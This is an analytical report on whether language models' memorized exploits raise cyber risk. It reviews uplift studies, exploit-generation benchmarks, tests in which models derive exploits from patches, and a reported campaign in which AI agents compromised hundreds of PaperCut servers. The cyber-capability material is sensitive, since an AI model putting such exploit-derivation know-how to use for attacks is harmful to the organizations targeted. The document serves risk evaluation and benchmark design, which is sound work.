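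Some of the worst outcomes may also depend on more than the first exploit. An attacker who gets into a power company through an old flaw still has to find and understand the control systems, which no memorized exploit does. Other attacks may need a zero-day for the first step but only old exploits after that, because companies often patch their internal machines less carefully than the ones facing the internet. A model with both would be more dangerous than one with only the zero-day.

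### From a working exploit to a higher risk

The argument is right that it makes no difference to the victim where a model learned an exploit. But a model that remembers exploits raises the risk only if it lets some attackers do something they could not have done as easily without it.

So far, real incidents give mixed evidence. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. According to Townsend, AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Investigators will often be unable to tell whether an attacker used a model, so the true share could be considerably higher. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google and Mandiant have found an AI framework exploiting patched flaws without human input. This is a clear case of a model doing an attacker's work, though it doesn't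 show whether the exploits came from memory.

Moody's analysts expect high computing costs and restricted access to the strongest models to hold back large autonomous campaigns, but only for a while. As attacks get cheaper, they say, small and mid-sized companies could become worth attacking. That would increase risk even if every exploit were years old, because attackers would target companies they had previously left alone.

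But the work-averse attacker is also a problem for the conclusion. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers seldom build their own attack technology and mostly take it from a shared pool, some of which is sold on underground markets. An attacker who already has an exploit gains nothing from a model that remembers the same one. When more attackers reuse old exploits, those exploits become more important, but it also becomes less likely that the exploit itself is what an attacker lacks.

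## What a model adds when the exploit is already public

Metasploit, a free toolkit for penetration testers, contains large numbers of ready-made exploits, including many that a model is likely to remember. The user picks an exploit, points it at a target and chooses what to run after the break-in. *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) explains that when someone publishes a new exploit, the toolkit's community typically adds it quickly, sometimes within hours. A model that remembers the same exploits may therefore add little.

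### Public exploits and packaged exploits

The history of these toolkits suggests that making public knowledge easier to use increases attacks. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes "script kiddies", attackers who understood little about computers but could break into systems by running tools that other people had written. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew.

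Some figures fit this account. Kenna Security's *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?* puts the chance that attackers exploit a flaw at 3.7%, rising to 37.1% if an exploit is available in a form as easy to run as a Metasploit module. In Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which covers CVEs published from 2017 to 2020, exploited CVEs with published exploit code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as exploited CVEs without it.

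These are correlations, and people tend to write modules for flaws in popular software, which attackers would want to exploit anyway. But some of the effect is probably causal, because the modules save attackers so much work.

An exploit can therefore be public and still take skill to use. A model might turn an obscure blog post into something a beginner can run, as Metasploit does for famous exploits. A model adds less for flaws that Metasploit already covers, which tend to be the famous ones that models remember best. In the Equifax simulation, for example, Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own exploit for the Struts flaw. But it was working on Kali Linux, which normally includes Metasploit, and Metasploit has had a module for that flaw since 2017. A person on the same system who recognized Struts could probably have used the module.

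### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the best available alternative, so the same model can give one attacker a lot of uplift and another none.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework on this idea to assess the danger of publishing a model's weights. They define marginal risk as the extra risk of misuse beyond what already exists from closed models or from older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps. Applied to a model that remembers exploits, it asks an evaluator to:

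1. Identify the threat: who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish what those attackers can already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues list Metasploit at this step.
3. Establish how well existing defences stop them.
4. Measure how much the model adds, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond, perhaps by using models themselves.
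6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A benchmark score provides at most half of what the fourth step requires, because it measures success with the model but not without it. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed had not completed all the steps. They concluded that these studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the risks were imaginary.

When they applied the framework to automated vulnerability detection, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had good tools for finding flaws and there was no known case of a malicious user automating the work with an open model. The framework's six steps are still useful, but that judgment is now out of date. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and models have since found and exploited previously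 unknown flaws in major software.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. A company could compare its new model with a search engine, with Metasploit or with a rival's model that is already public. The rival's model makes sense as the baseline for a single release, because people could still use it if the company withheld its own. But repeating this comparison with each release can hide a large change. For example, if five successive models each raise novices' success rate by six percentage points, each improvement looks small, but together they raise the rate from 20% to 50%. Sixteen practitioners of uplift studies also raised shifting baselines as one of the difficulties, according to an abstract quoted by Signature Science.

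### What recall could add to a search engine

A model might help an attacker choose the right exploit, adapt it, repair it when it fails, run many attempts at once, or work without an internet connection. The evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others, and most don't require the model to have memorized anything about the flaw being exploited.

Choosing an exploit by searching the web is hard for people who don't know what to search for. Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, in *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, watched 37 beginners attempt 51 exercises in exploiting small programs. The participants could search the web freely and received a hint every ten minutes, starting with the name of the flaw. Thirty were stuck until a hint identified the flaw. One made seven searches in six minutes without a clear idea of what to look for. A model can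 respond to a vague description, so it should help here. It would probably help less with known flaws in real products, because a scan often reveals the product's name and version, which are good search terms.

Models have not always chosen well from memory. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) tested AI agents on CVE-2021-42013, a flaw in the Apache web server. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes exploited it from their own knowledge, but the paper attributes some of those successes to luck. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more reliable. Because new vulnerabilities keep appearing after a model's training ends, the paper still recommends giving agents a regularly updated CVE database, which would let them look up vulnerabilities instead of recalling them.

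There is better evidence that people need help adapting exploits. In the study by Mattei and colleagues, 21 of the 25 beginners who became visibly frustrated did so while trying to apply an exploit from a web page to their own target. Two participants found the same forum page with step-by-step instructions. One returned to it nine times and completed the step, while the other could not follow it and had to search for a different explanation.

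Twelve of the beginners used a language model, with mixed results. One got a complete solution from it. Another asked it to convert a number into text, received a wrong answer and built the attack around the mistake. These interviews ended in April 2024, and current models make far fewer errors of this kind.

Models used to be clearly weak at repairing failed attacks. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested GPT-4, other models of its period and several agent programs on practice machines. Agents repeated malformed commands even after feedback that should have corrected them, and some reran steps they had already completed. Newer agents can complete whole attacks with very little help. But repairing and adapting an exploit are useful skills whether the model remembered the exploit or just downloaded it.

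A model adds most when the targets differ enough that a fixed script would fail on many of them. An attacker can also make many attempts at once by running as many copies of the model as the budget allows, but older software can do this too. A conventional scanner can check a long list of targets for known flaws, and scripts can launch standard exploits against whatever it finds.

Working offline is the only one of the five advantages that strictly requires the model to have memorized the exploit. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people can run open models on their own hardware, where the developer doesn't see what they do. Schneier on Security predicts that such models will pass from person to person as hacking tools once did. There appears to be no controlled study of how much offline recall helps an attacker. A downloaded copy of Metasploit also works offline, so a model would mostly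 help with exploits that Metasploit doesn't include.

### Studies of people with and without a model

The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment that gives some people a model and withholds it from others. RAND ran one for the UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026). RAND randomly assigned 157 participants, half to a group with AI access and half to a control group. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each simulating an operation from start to finish.

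On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so the true effect could be zero or much larger than measured.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. Both figures exclude everyone who failed, so if AI let some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, the novice figure understates the speedup. Safety training also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of the people refused needed at least three follow-ups.

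AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. These early gains are weak evidence that remembered exploits were not the main benefit, because an attacker usually has to find a target and identify a flaw before needing an exploit.

The result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands itself. Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human operators did little except deal with programs that had stopped responding.

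The participants in the original trial used chatbots, so they had to ask the right questions, understand the answers and carry out the steps. An agent does most of this itself. As the human contributes less, a novice's success rate should get closer to the score the model achieves alone. However, Sperisen and colleagues did not compare novices using the agent with a control group. They also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target, so at least one attack was easier than it should have been.

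*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, is more relevant to exploits that are already public because its baseline was web access. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight attack tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

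A second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small experiment, was less conclusive. It gave a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it (confidence interval 46% to 72%), where 50% means no difference. Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of that could be chance, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

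Earlier results were less positive. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, spent an hour on one attack challenge with search engines, then an hour on another with the model Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Practice could also explain the novices' improvement, since everyone used the model second. One participant said the model was good at suggesting next steps but bad at identifying specific exploits to try.

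Whether novices gain the most is not settled. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day competition in which Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams had sizeable gains, while less-skilled teams did worse. Hack The Box calls the comparison controlled, but it was not a randomized trial, so the AI teams may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. The company also sells security training, so it has an interest in finding that skill still matters.

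*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) offers a possible reason the weaker teams struggled. The study observed 41 people using an AI assistant in a 24-hour CTF and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. Poor prompts and missing context often limited the human players more than the model's reasoning did. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, in about a fifth of the cumulative running time and for $96. All 17 challenges were new, so a model can evidently add a lot without recalling an exploit for the particular target.

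None of these studies isolates what recall adds. A researcher could measure it by giving two groups internet access and a toolkit, but giving only one group a model. Half of the targets would have flaws disclosed before the model's training cutoff, and the other half would have flaws disclosed after it. Results from the group without the model would show whether one set was easier to exploit or search for. As a hypothetical example, if the model raised the success rate by 30 percentage points on the older flaws and 25 on the newer ones, after adjusting for any difference in difficulty, recall would account for about five points. The real difference could be much larger or close to zero.

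### Success rate and throughput

Even a perfect experiment could lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how success is measured. In an example with invented numbers, a novice breaks into 20 of 100 targets with known flaws when using a search engine and 50 when using a model. An expert breaks into 80 with the search engine and 82 with the model. The model also cuts the expert's time per attempt from four hours to ten minutes, while the novice takes four hours either way.

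| Attacker and tool | Success rate | Attempts in an eight-hour day | Expected break-ins per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with search | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Novice with model | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Expert with search | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Expert with model | 82% | 48 | 39.4 |

The model raises the novice's expected success rate by 30 points, from a fifth of targets to half, and the expert's by only two, so by this measure it mainly helps beginners. Measured by throughput, it helps the expert far more, adding about 38 break-ins a day compared with 0.6 for the novice. Policymakers would have to consider both measures to account for the expert's additional break-ins, which make up most of the total, and the novice's higher chance of success.

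Changing the baseline can remove nearly all of the expert's uplift. If the expert already had a toolkit that took ten minutes per attempt and worked on 80% of the targets, they could expect 38.4 break-ins a day without the model, so the model would add only about one.

The expert's higher throughput also matters less if there are few targets and they stay vulnerable. With only 100 to attack, the expert would need 50 working days without the model and just over two with it, but would break into 80 without it and 82 with it. If owners patched half of the remaining targets every 87 days, the expert would break into about 61 without the model and 81 with it. The model barely changes the chance of success on a vulnerable target, but without it, the expert would reach many targets only after they had been patched.

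A benchmark score doesn't show uplift, whether uplift is measured by additional targets compromised or by time saved. A model that broke into 82 of 100 targets on its own would score 82% whether existing tools already worked on 80 of the targets or none, and whether each attempt took ten minutes or ten hours.

Evaluators could fill part of this gap by running conventional tools against the same targets and recording the time and cost of every attempt. PentestEval includes such a comparison. Its baseline for writing exploits searched Metasploit for a matching module, using details such as the CVE number and product name. Evaluators could learn more about recall from this comparison if they gave the models no proof of concept. A model that succeeded only where Metasploit already had a module would offer an attacker much less than one that also succeeded where Metasploit had none.

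## Public flaws for which no exploit exists yet

On the day a patch comes out, Metasploit usually has no module for the flaw, and a model that finished training months earlier has no exploit to recall. The flaw is public, so it counts as an n-day, but an attacker still has to work out how to exploit it. A model could have memorized thousands of old exploits and still fail at this. Newly patched flaws therefore test whether a model can develop an exploit without having memorized it, and testers can use the patched version to check the exploit.

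### Working backwards from a patch

The changes in a patch are only a clue to the flaw. If the new version rejects input above a certain length, the old version presumably accepted input that was too long. The attacker still has to find a way to send such input to that code from outside, confirm the guess by making the old version malfunction, and use the malfunction to take control of the program.

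Finding the change that fixes a flaw is easy in open-source software, because anyone can read the source code. With a closed product such as Windows, the attacker has only the compiled programs from before and after the update. Tools can reconstruct something like the original code from these, but without the variable names and structure that help a reader. An update may also contain many unrelated changes.

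According to Xiao and colleagues, writing an exploit for a public flaw used to be slow work for specialists. They cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. They also cite WannaCry, which spread 59 days after Microsoft's patch, but that example doesn't fit well because the exploit was older than the patch, so nobody had to derive it. It came from a leaked collection widely attributed to the US National Security Agency.

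### Anthropic's test on new patches

Xiao and colleagues measured how much of this work Claude models could do by themselves. They started with 18 patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and gave each of six models three attempts per flaw to produce a crash. Claude Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them in less than 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 11, and the older Opus 4.5 for only two.

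The models then tried to turn the crashes into full exploits. Mythos Preview built eight, the fastest in just under an hour and the slowest in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the remaining models built none.

These totals count a flaw as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. To measure reliability, the researchers ran 50 attempts per flaw on the crash task with three of the models. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. There is no such figure for full exploits.

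The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel. Mythos Preview used 18 of them to crash the machine within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It turned eight into full privilege escalations, going from an ordinary user's rights to control of the machine, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes but no escalations, although it came close in several attempts. Counting only crashes would have made the two models look fairly similar.

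The Windows flaws became public after every tested model's knowledge cutoff, which rules out recall of a published exploit about as well as any test can. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look one up. Xiao and colleagues don't say that the Firefox flaws also became public after the cutoffs. But the Firefox fixes reached users on 24 February and 24 March 2026, and half of them had been in the public source code for no more than 19 days by then. If the cutoffs all fell before the Windows flaws of January and February, most of the Firefox fixes probably came after the cutoffs too. The models could still use remembered techniques, as human experts do.

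The set-up made the task easier than a real attack in a few ways. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine alone, so a real attacker would also have to get past the rest of the browser's defences. The Windows flaws are only useful to someone who can already run a program on the machine. The testers also configured Windows to crash immediately when a model triggered a memory error, confirming that it had found the right place.

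Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those. The crashes are limited evidence against the ratings, because the ratings concern exploitation and a crash alone is not an exploit. But the model also built a full escalation for one flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

### Two benchmarks with older flaws

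Older flaws are a less reliable test because someone may have published an exploit before the model was trained. *ExploitBench* uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Each model received the patch and had 300 turns, with one tool use allowed per turn. It had three runs per flaw, with V8's normal defences on. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 flaws, at an average cost of $204 per run. None of the eight publicly available models did so on any flaw, though GPT-5.5 did once in a separate test, when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents.

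*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 21 for Mythos Preview because it also counts runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going. The two accounts also disagree about who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran the Claude models and the benchmark's authors verified the results, while *ExploitBench* states that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements.

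Public exploits for some of these flaws could easily have been in the training data. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw of this kind, and write-ups exist. *ExploitBench* dates its flaws to 2024 or later, but one of them, CVE-2023-6702, has a 2023 number, and people had published exploits for it.

The benchmark has two safeguards against recall, and neither is very strong. Its instructions tell the model that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should work only from what the tools return, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The grader reruns each exploit with the memory arranged differently, so that fixed addresses don't work. It rejected 429 submissions with fixed addresses, which the models had either guessed or leaked in an earlier run. But a well-written public exploit finds the addresses while it runs,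 so a model that remembered one could adapt it to the grader and pass.

The logs are more reassuring, because in them the researchers saw models recall general techniques, then read the patch and build up control step by step, rather than reproduce a known exploit. They don't claim to have ruled out memory in every run. For CVE-2023-6702, the published exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that almost always worked. According to Cheng and colleagues, Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's two authors, had privately discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. So even though this flaw had public exploits, the model's exploit was largely its own work.

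The eight public models had presumably trained on many of the same write-ups, but none of them got full code execution on any flaw in the main test. Training on the write-ups was evidently not enough, though it may still have helped Mythos Preview, which may have retained more of them.

*ExploitGym* is much larger, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. It withheld the patch but supplied a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, so the models started with roughly the equivalent of a proof of concept. With the defences turned off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%).

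A model could recall an exploit for some of these flaws, but probably not for most. Some of the 193 Linux flaws came from a Google competition that publishes a complete exploit and write-up for each entry. Complete exploits for the other flaws are not widely available. The benchmark was built without a complete exploit for every task, so some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the Linux flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12, but the published breakdown doesn't separate the competition entries from the rest.

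AI judges also read the successful runs and rejected any in which the model had reproduced a known public exploit or used a different flaw from the assigned one. Before these rejections, Mythos Preview had 226 successes and GPT-5.5 had 210. The researchers read some of the logs and found that the models had usually noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. They add that a model may also already know about flaws in an old version of a program. The rejected runs could therefore include both impressive discoveries and recall.

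One case in *ExploitGym* is a particularly clear example of derivation. An automated testing system reported a V8 flaw in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff. The model received a brief description of the flaw and a five-line program that crashed a debugging version of V8 but produced a harmless error on the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out why, found a way to make the normal version misread memory, and then ran its own code. It could no longer run its own code once the researchers turned V8's defences back on.

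When the researchers reran all the successful tasks with standard defences enabled, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Some of that fall is probably due to chance, since they reran only the successes.

Scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable even on the same software. Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in *ExploitBench* with defences on, but only 21% of those in *ExploitGym* with defences off. *ExploitBench* gave it the patch and three tries at flaws that security researchers had mostly judged worth attacking. Many of the V8 flaws in *ExploitGym* came from automated testing, which often finds crashes with little potential for exploitation. Public exploits could also explain part of the gap, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to tell.

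### Flaws with nothing to copy

The surest way to rule out a published exploit is to test models on an unpublished flaw. In January 2026, security researcher Sean Heelan described such an experiment in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Heelan then asked agents using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit it under six combinations of defences and goals. Because the flaw was a zero-day rather than an n-day, the agents also had no patch to study.

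In Heelan's tests on QuickJS, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most of these successes took less than an hour and cost about $30 or less per run. In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file even though Heelan had removed every function QuickJS normally uses to do so and added several layers of protection. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other attempts that ran in parallel.

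Memory still played a part in this. The exploits bypassed the defences through known gaps that human exploit writers also use. Heelan had not seen GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario before and could not find it written down, but suspects that some professionals know it. The order and combination of the steps were new because the flaw was new. Heelan warns that QuickJS has at most a tenth of the code of the engines in Chrome and Firefox, so success against it did not prove that these models could attack a major browser. Mythos Preview has since exploited both of those engines.

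Tests on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, provide similar evidence. Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after 1 January 2026, which is after every model's knowledge cutoff. The models had to both find and exploit each flaw in a simulation. Only Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, with eight tries at each.

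### The PaperCut attacks

A real attacker used AI in much the same way a few months later. On 27 August 2026, PaperCut, which makes print management software for schools and companies, warned customers that attackers were breaking into servers running its products. The next day it released emergency patches and disclosed two flaws that together let an outsider run code on a PaperCut server. Horizon3's *PaperCut NG/MF Authentication Bypass and Unsafe Dynamic Class Loading Vulnerabilities* dates the first observed attacks to 26 August, so somebody was already exploiting the flaws as zero-days.

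The largest known campaign came from an attacker who started after the disclosure. GreyNoise, which runs decoy systems to observe attackers, reconstructed the campaign. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August the attacker, who was probably a Russian speaker, set up a workspace, downloaded PaperCut's advisory and the software from before and after the patch, and searched the internet for public exploits. Within about an hour the attacker was comparing the versions and developing exploits. The first real victim, in Australia, followed at 18:39, just under four hours after the start.

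The next morning, hundreds of AI agents began working through a list of targets. They got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the time the campaign ended on 2 September, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries, and nearly half of the servers were in education. GreyNoise saw the attacker take over the whole Windows network at only 12 organizations, but the attacker did not immediately follow up on every break-in, so the others did not necessarily resist a takeover.

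The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GreyNoise doesn't say which version. DeepSeek is known for cheap models whose weights anyone can download, so this one was probably not among the most capable of the time.

No model in use on 31 August could have memorized exploits for flaws disclosed three or four days earlier, but the attacker could have found one online. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) first appeared on 28 August and explains how the attack works. By 31 August it also mentioned a Metasploit module, without giving the time the module became available. GreyNoise reports that the attacker searched for exploits, but not whether the search found any.

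The attacker left a directory of working files open to the internet, and the files suggest that at least some of the work was original. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes comparing the patched and unpatched versions, followed by tests in a private lab before any attack on a public server. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, from the security company Hunt.io, reports a second way into PaperCut that the attacker had tested separately from the two disclosed flaws. Someone who had only downloaded an exploit would not have needed to do this. But comparing versions also helps in adapting a public exploit, so the attacker may have combined looking up exploits, adapting them and deriving new ones.

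Memory could have helped with almost every part of the attack other than the exploit. The model may have known PaperCut's software well, because security companies wrote at length about an earlier flaw in it that several criminal groups exploited in 2023. Once inside, the attacker used well-known public tools to collect passwords and move through the network. Some victims had never patched two Windows flaws from 2021, and the attacker took over their networks with a standard attack that any recent model would probably remember.

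Blackpoint Cyber thinks AI mainly saved labour and contributed no new technique. The attacker's files list 291 failed targets, grouped by what went wrong. In 161 cases the attack apparently ran but did not produce the expected output, and in 60 it ran code but could not create an administrator account. The attacker then fixed the tools and tried again, using a script that allowed up to 100 rounds of retries. A model that could only reproduce a finished exploit would have been little help with this work.

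Some of the victims may have patched promptly. On 1 September, when the attacker's agents were already at work, Rapid7 warned that the first two emergency patches did not fully protect customers and that everyone needed a third.

### How remembered exploits lose value

The PaperCut attacker reached most victims within a week of disclosure, but a model that relies on memory always starts much later. Suppose a model comes out six months after its knowledge cutoff and has been in use for three more, so that even the newest exploit it remembers is about 270 days old. If the median of 87 days to patch that Moody's reported is treated as a half-life, the share of systems still exposed after *t* days is

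2<sup>−*t*/87</sup>

After 270 days, or 3.1 half-lives, that is about 12%.

The model has also memorized exploits for older flaws, so the total should include them. Each unpatched flaw on each machine counts as one opening. If vendors disclose flaws at a steady rate and each flaw affects the same number of machines, then flaws more than 270 days old account for 12% of all current openings. This matches the earlier figure because exponential decay falls by the same proportion over any period of a given length. The other 88% are too recent for the model to have memorized, and an attacker would have to look up or derive exploits for them. The recent rise in disclosures would make the memorized share even smaller.

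But the rate of patching falls over time, because well-run machines get patched early and those still unpatched are increasingly the neglected ones. A half-life would be accurate only if every unpatched machine were equally likely to get the patch tomorrow, however long it had gone without one. Suppose that 10% of machines never get patched and the rest get patched at a constant rate that keeps the overall median at 87 days.

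| Time since disclosure | Still exposed if all machines patch at the same rate | Still exposed if 10% never patch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 95% | 94% |
| 87 days | 50% | 50% |
| 270 days | 12% | 17% |
| 1 year | 5% | 13% |
| 3 years | 0.02% | 10% |

The columns are nearly identical for the first three months, but after three years they differ by a factor of about 600. The 10% is invented, but the PaperCut attacks show that a long tail exists. With a single half-life of 87 days, only about one machine in a million would still have a Windows flaw from 2021, yet the attacker found such machines among a few hundred victims.

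Some machines stay vulnerable long after a patch is released, for several reasons. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, many of which can only be updated by the manufacturer or during rare maintenance periods. Vendors also stop supporting old versions. PaperCut's emergency patches covered versions 24 to 26, so customers with anything older had to upgrade first. The number of exposed machines can also rise, because people restore old backups and install outdated components, as in many of the Log4j downloads in 2025.

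If a tenth of machines never got patches, nearly 60% of all openings from the past five years' flaws would be more than 270 days old, compared with 12% under the simple half-life. Remembered exploits could therefore cover a small minority of the openings or most of them, even if the median is the same.

However, most of those old openings would be on the same neglected machines. An attacker needs only one way in, so a model that remembers 50 exploits for a machine is hardly more dangerous to its owner than a model that remembers one good one. Memorized exploits give an attacker many ways into that tenth of the machines, but access to few of the others.

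The ability to derive exploits quickly matters most for machines whose owners patch quickly. On a network where the number of unpatched machines halves every 87 days, an exploit that arrives 30 days after the patch still works on 79% of machines, and having it on the first day raises that only to 99%. Under Windows Autopatch, an update typically goes out to 90% of a fleet within a week. An exploit that took a month to write would work on almost none of those machines, while one that took a few hours could arrive before most of them had the update.

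## What scores and safety thresholds should count

Suppose a model attempts 100 attack tasks. In 60 of them the target has an old flaw with a public exploit, and the model solves 48 (80%). In the other 40 the flaw became public after the model's knowledge cutoff and nobody has published an exploit. The model solves 10 of those (25%), so its overall score is 58%.

How well an attacker would do with this model depends on the targets. If every target has one flaw, either old or fresh, and *w* is the share with old flaws, the expected success rate is

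0.80*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*)

An attacker targeting neglected servers, 90% of which have old flaws, can expect to break into 74.5% of them. If only 10% of the targets have old flaws, the expected rate is 30.5%. The score of 58% is right only for an attacker whose targets have the same mix as the test, with 60% old flaws and 40% fresh ones.

Whether the 58% is too high depends on which targets it is supposed to predict. It is 27.5 points too high for the well-maintained targets and 16.5 points too low for the neglected ones. Someone who regards recall as contamination might call the score inflated, but prior access to test material is also contamination only relative to a claimed ability.

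A benchmark's mix of tasks is a poor guide to an attacker's. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used in September 2026 covers 502 flaws in ordinary programs, 181 in the JavaScript engine V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. Attackers are unlikely to divide their time in those proportions.

### Estimating the mix of targets

*w* is hard to set because some attackers can control it. A criminal with no particular victim in mind can choose to attack only servers with old flaws, which makes *w* equal to 1 and the expected success rate 80%. For such attackers, the model's result on its best group of tasks is a better guide to expected success than any average.

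Sorting flaws into two groups may also be too simple. *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 88% of the critical and high-severity problems the security company Armadin found in tests for its clients did not appear in any vendor's advisory. Armadin sells such tests, and its clients may not be typical. But some serious weaknesses belong in neither group, because a weak password or a badly configured server has no patch and no CVE number.

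If 88% of an attacker's openings were of this third kind, the dispute about recall would matter much less, because replacing all of the remaining 12% with fresh flaws instead of old ones would lower the example model's expected success rate by less than seven percentage points.

Happe and Cito point to research that divides security work in a similar way. Taking programs apart and writing exploits are highly relevant skills for security researchers, while penetration testers spend more of their effort on misconfigurations and known vulnerabilities. Happe and Cito advise test designers to identify their audience and choose tasks to suit it.

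Even a correct success rate is only part of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) models each attack scenario separately, using four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm if it does. It first estimates these factors for attackers who use little or no AI, then uses benchmark scores as evidence of how much AI changes them.

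A scenario with a lower success rate can easily cause more harm. In an invented example, 1,000 attacks on neglected small firms, at 74.5% success and $20,000 of damage each, would cost about $15 million. A hundred attacks on well-run large firms, at 30.5% success and $1 million each, would cost about $30 million. Both totals include damage that the attackers could have done without the model. An evaluator who used only the 58% figure would get both totals wrong.

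### Discarding, counting or separating recalled successes

Evaluators can rarely tell which successes were recalled, so those who want to exclude them usually test only on flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. In the example, this leaves a score of 25%, which is the right number for judging how the model handles flaws with no published exploit.

A score that counts only flaws published after the model's training cutoff leaves out the 48 successes on old flaws. This is why Happe and Cito object to relying on cutoff dates when corporate networks still run legacy services. If 90% of the flaws in a network are old, its manager would see a score of 25% when the expected success rate is about three times as high.

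A test of fresh flaws also goes out of date. Flaws published in the summer of 2026 are new to a model with a training cutoff that May, but a model with an October cutoff may have seen them in training. The evaluator has to keep replacing the flaws, and some of the difference between two models' scores may then come from one set being harder than the other.

Happe and Cito's alternative is to randomize names, passwords and file paths, which lets a test keep the older techniques. A model that has memorized a walkthrough can no longer use the password it remembers, but the exploit for the old flaw still works, as it would on a real network. This is a good design for studying unpatched systems because it stops models from reusing answers specific to the test while still letting them use exploits they remember. It doesn't show whether the model recalled the exploit or worked it out.

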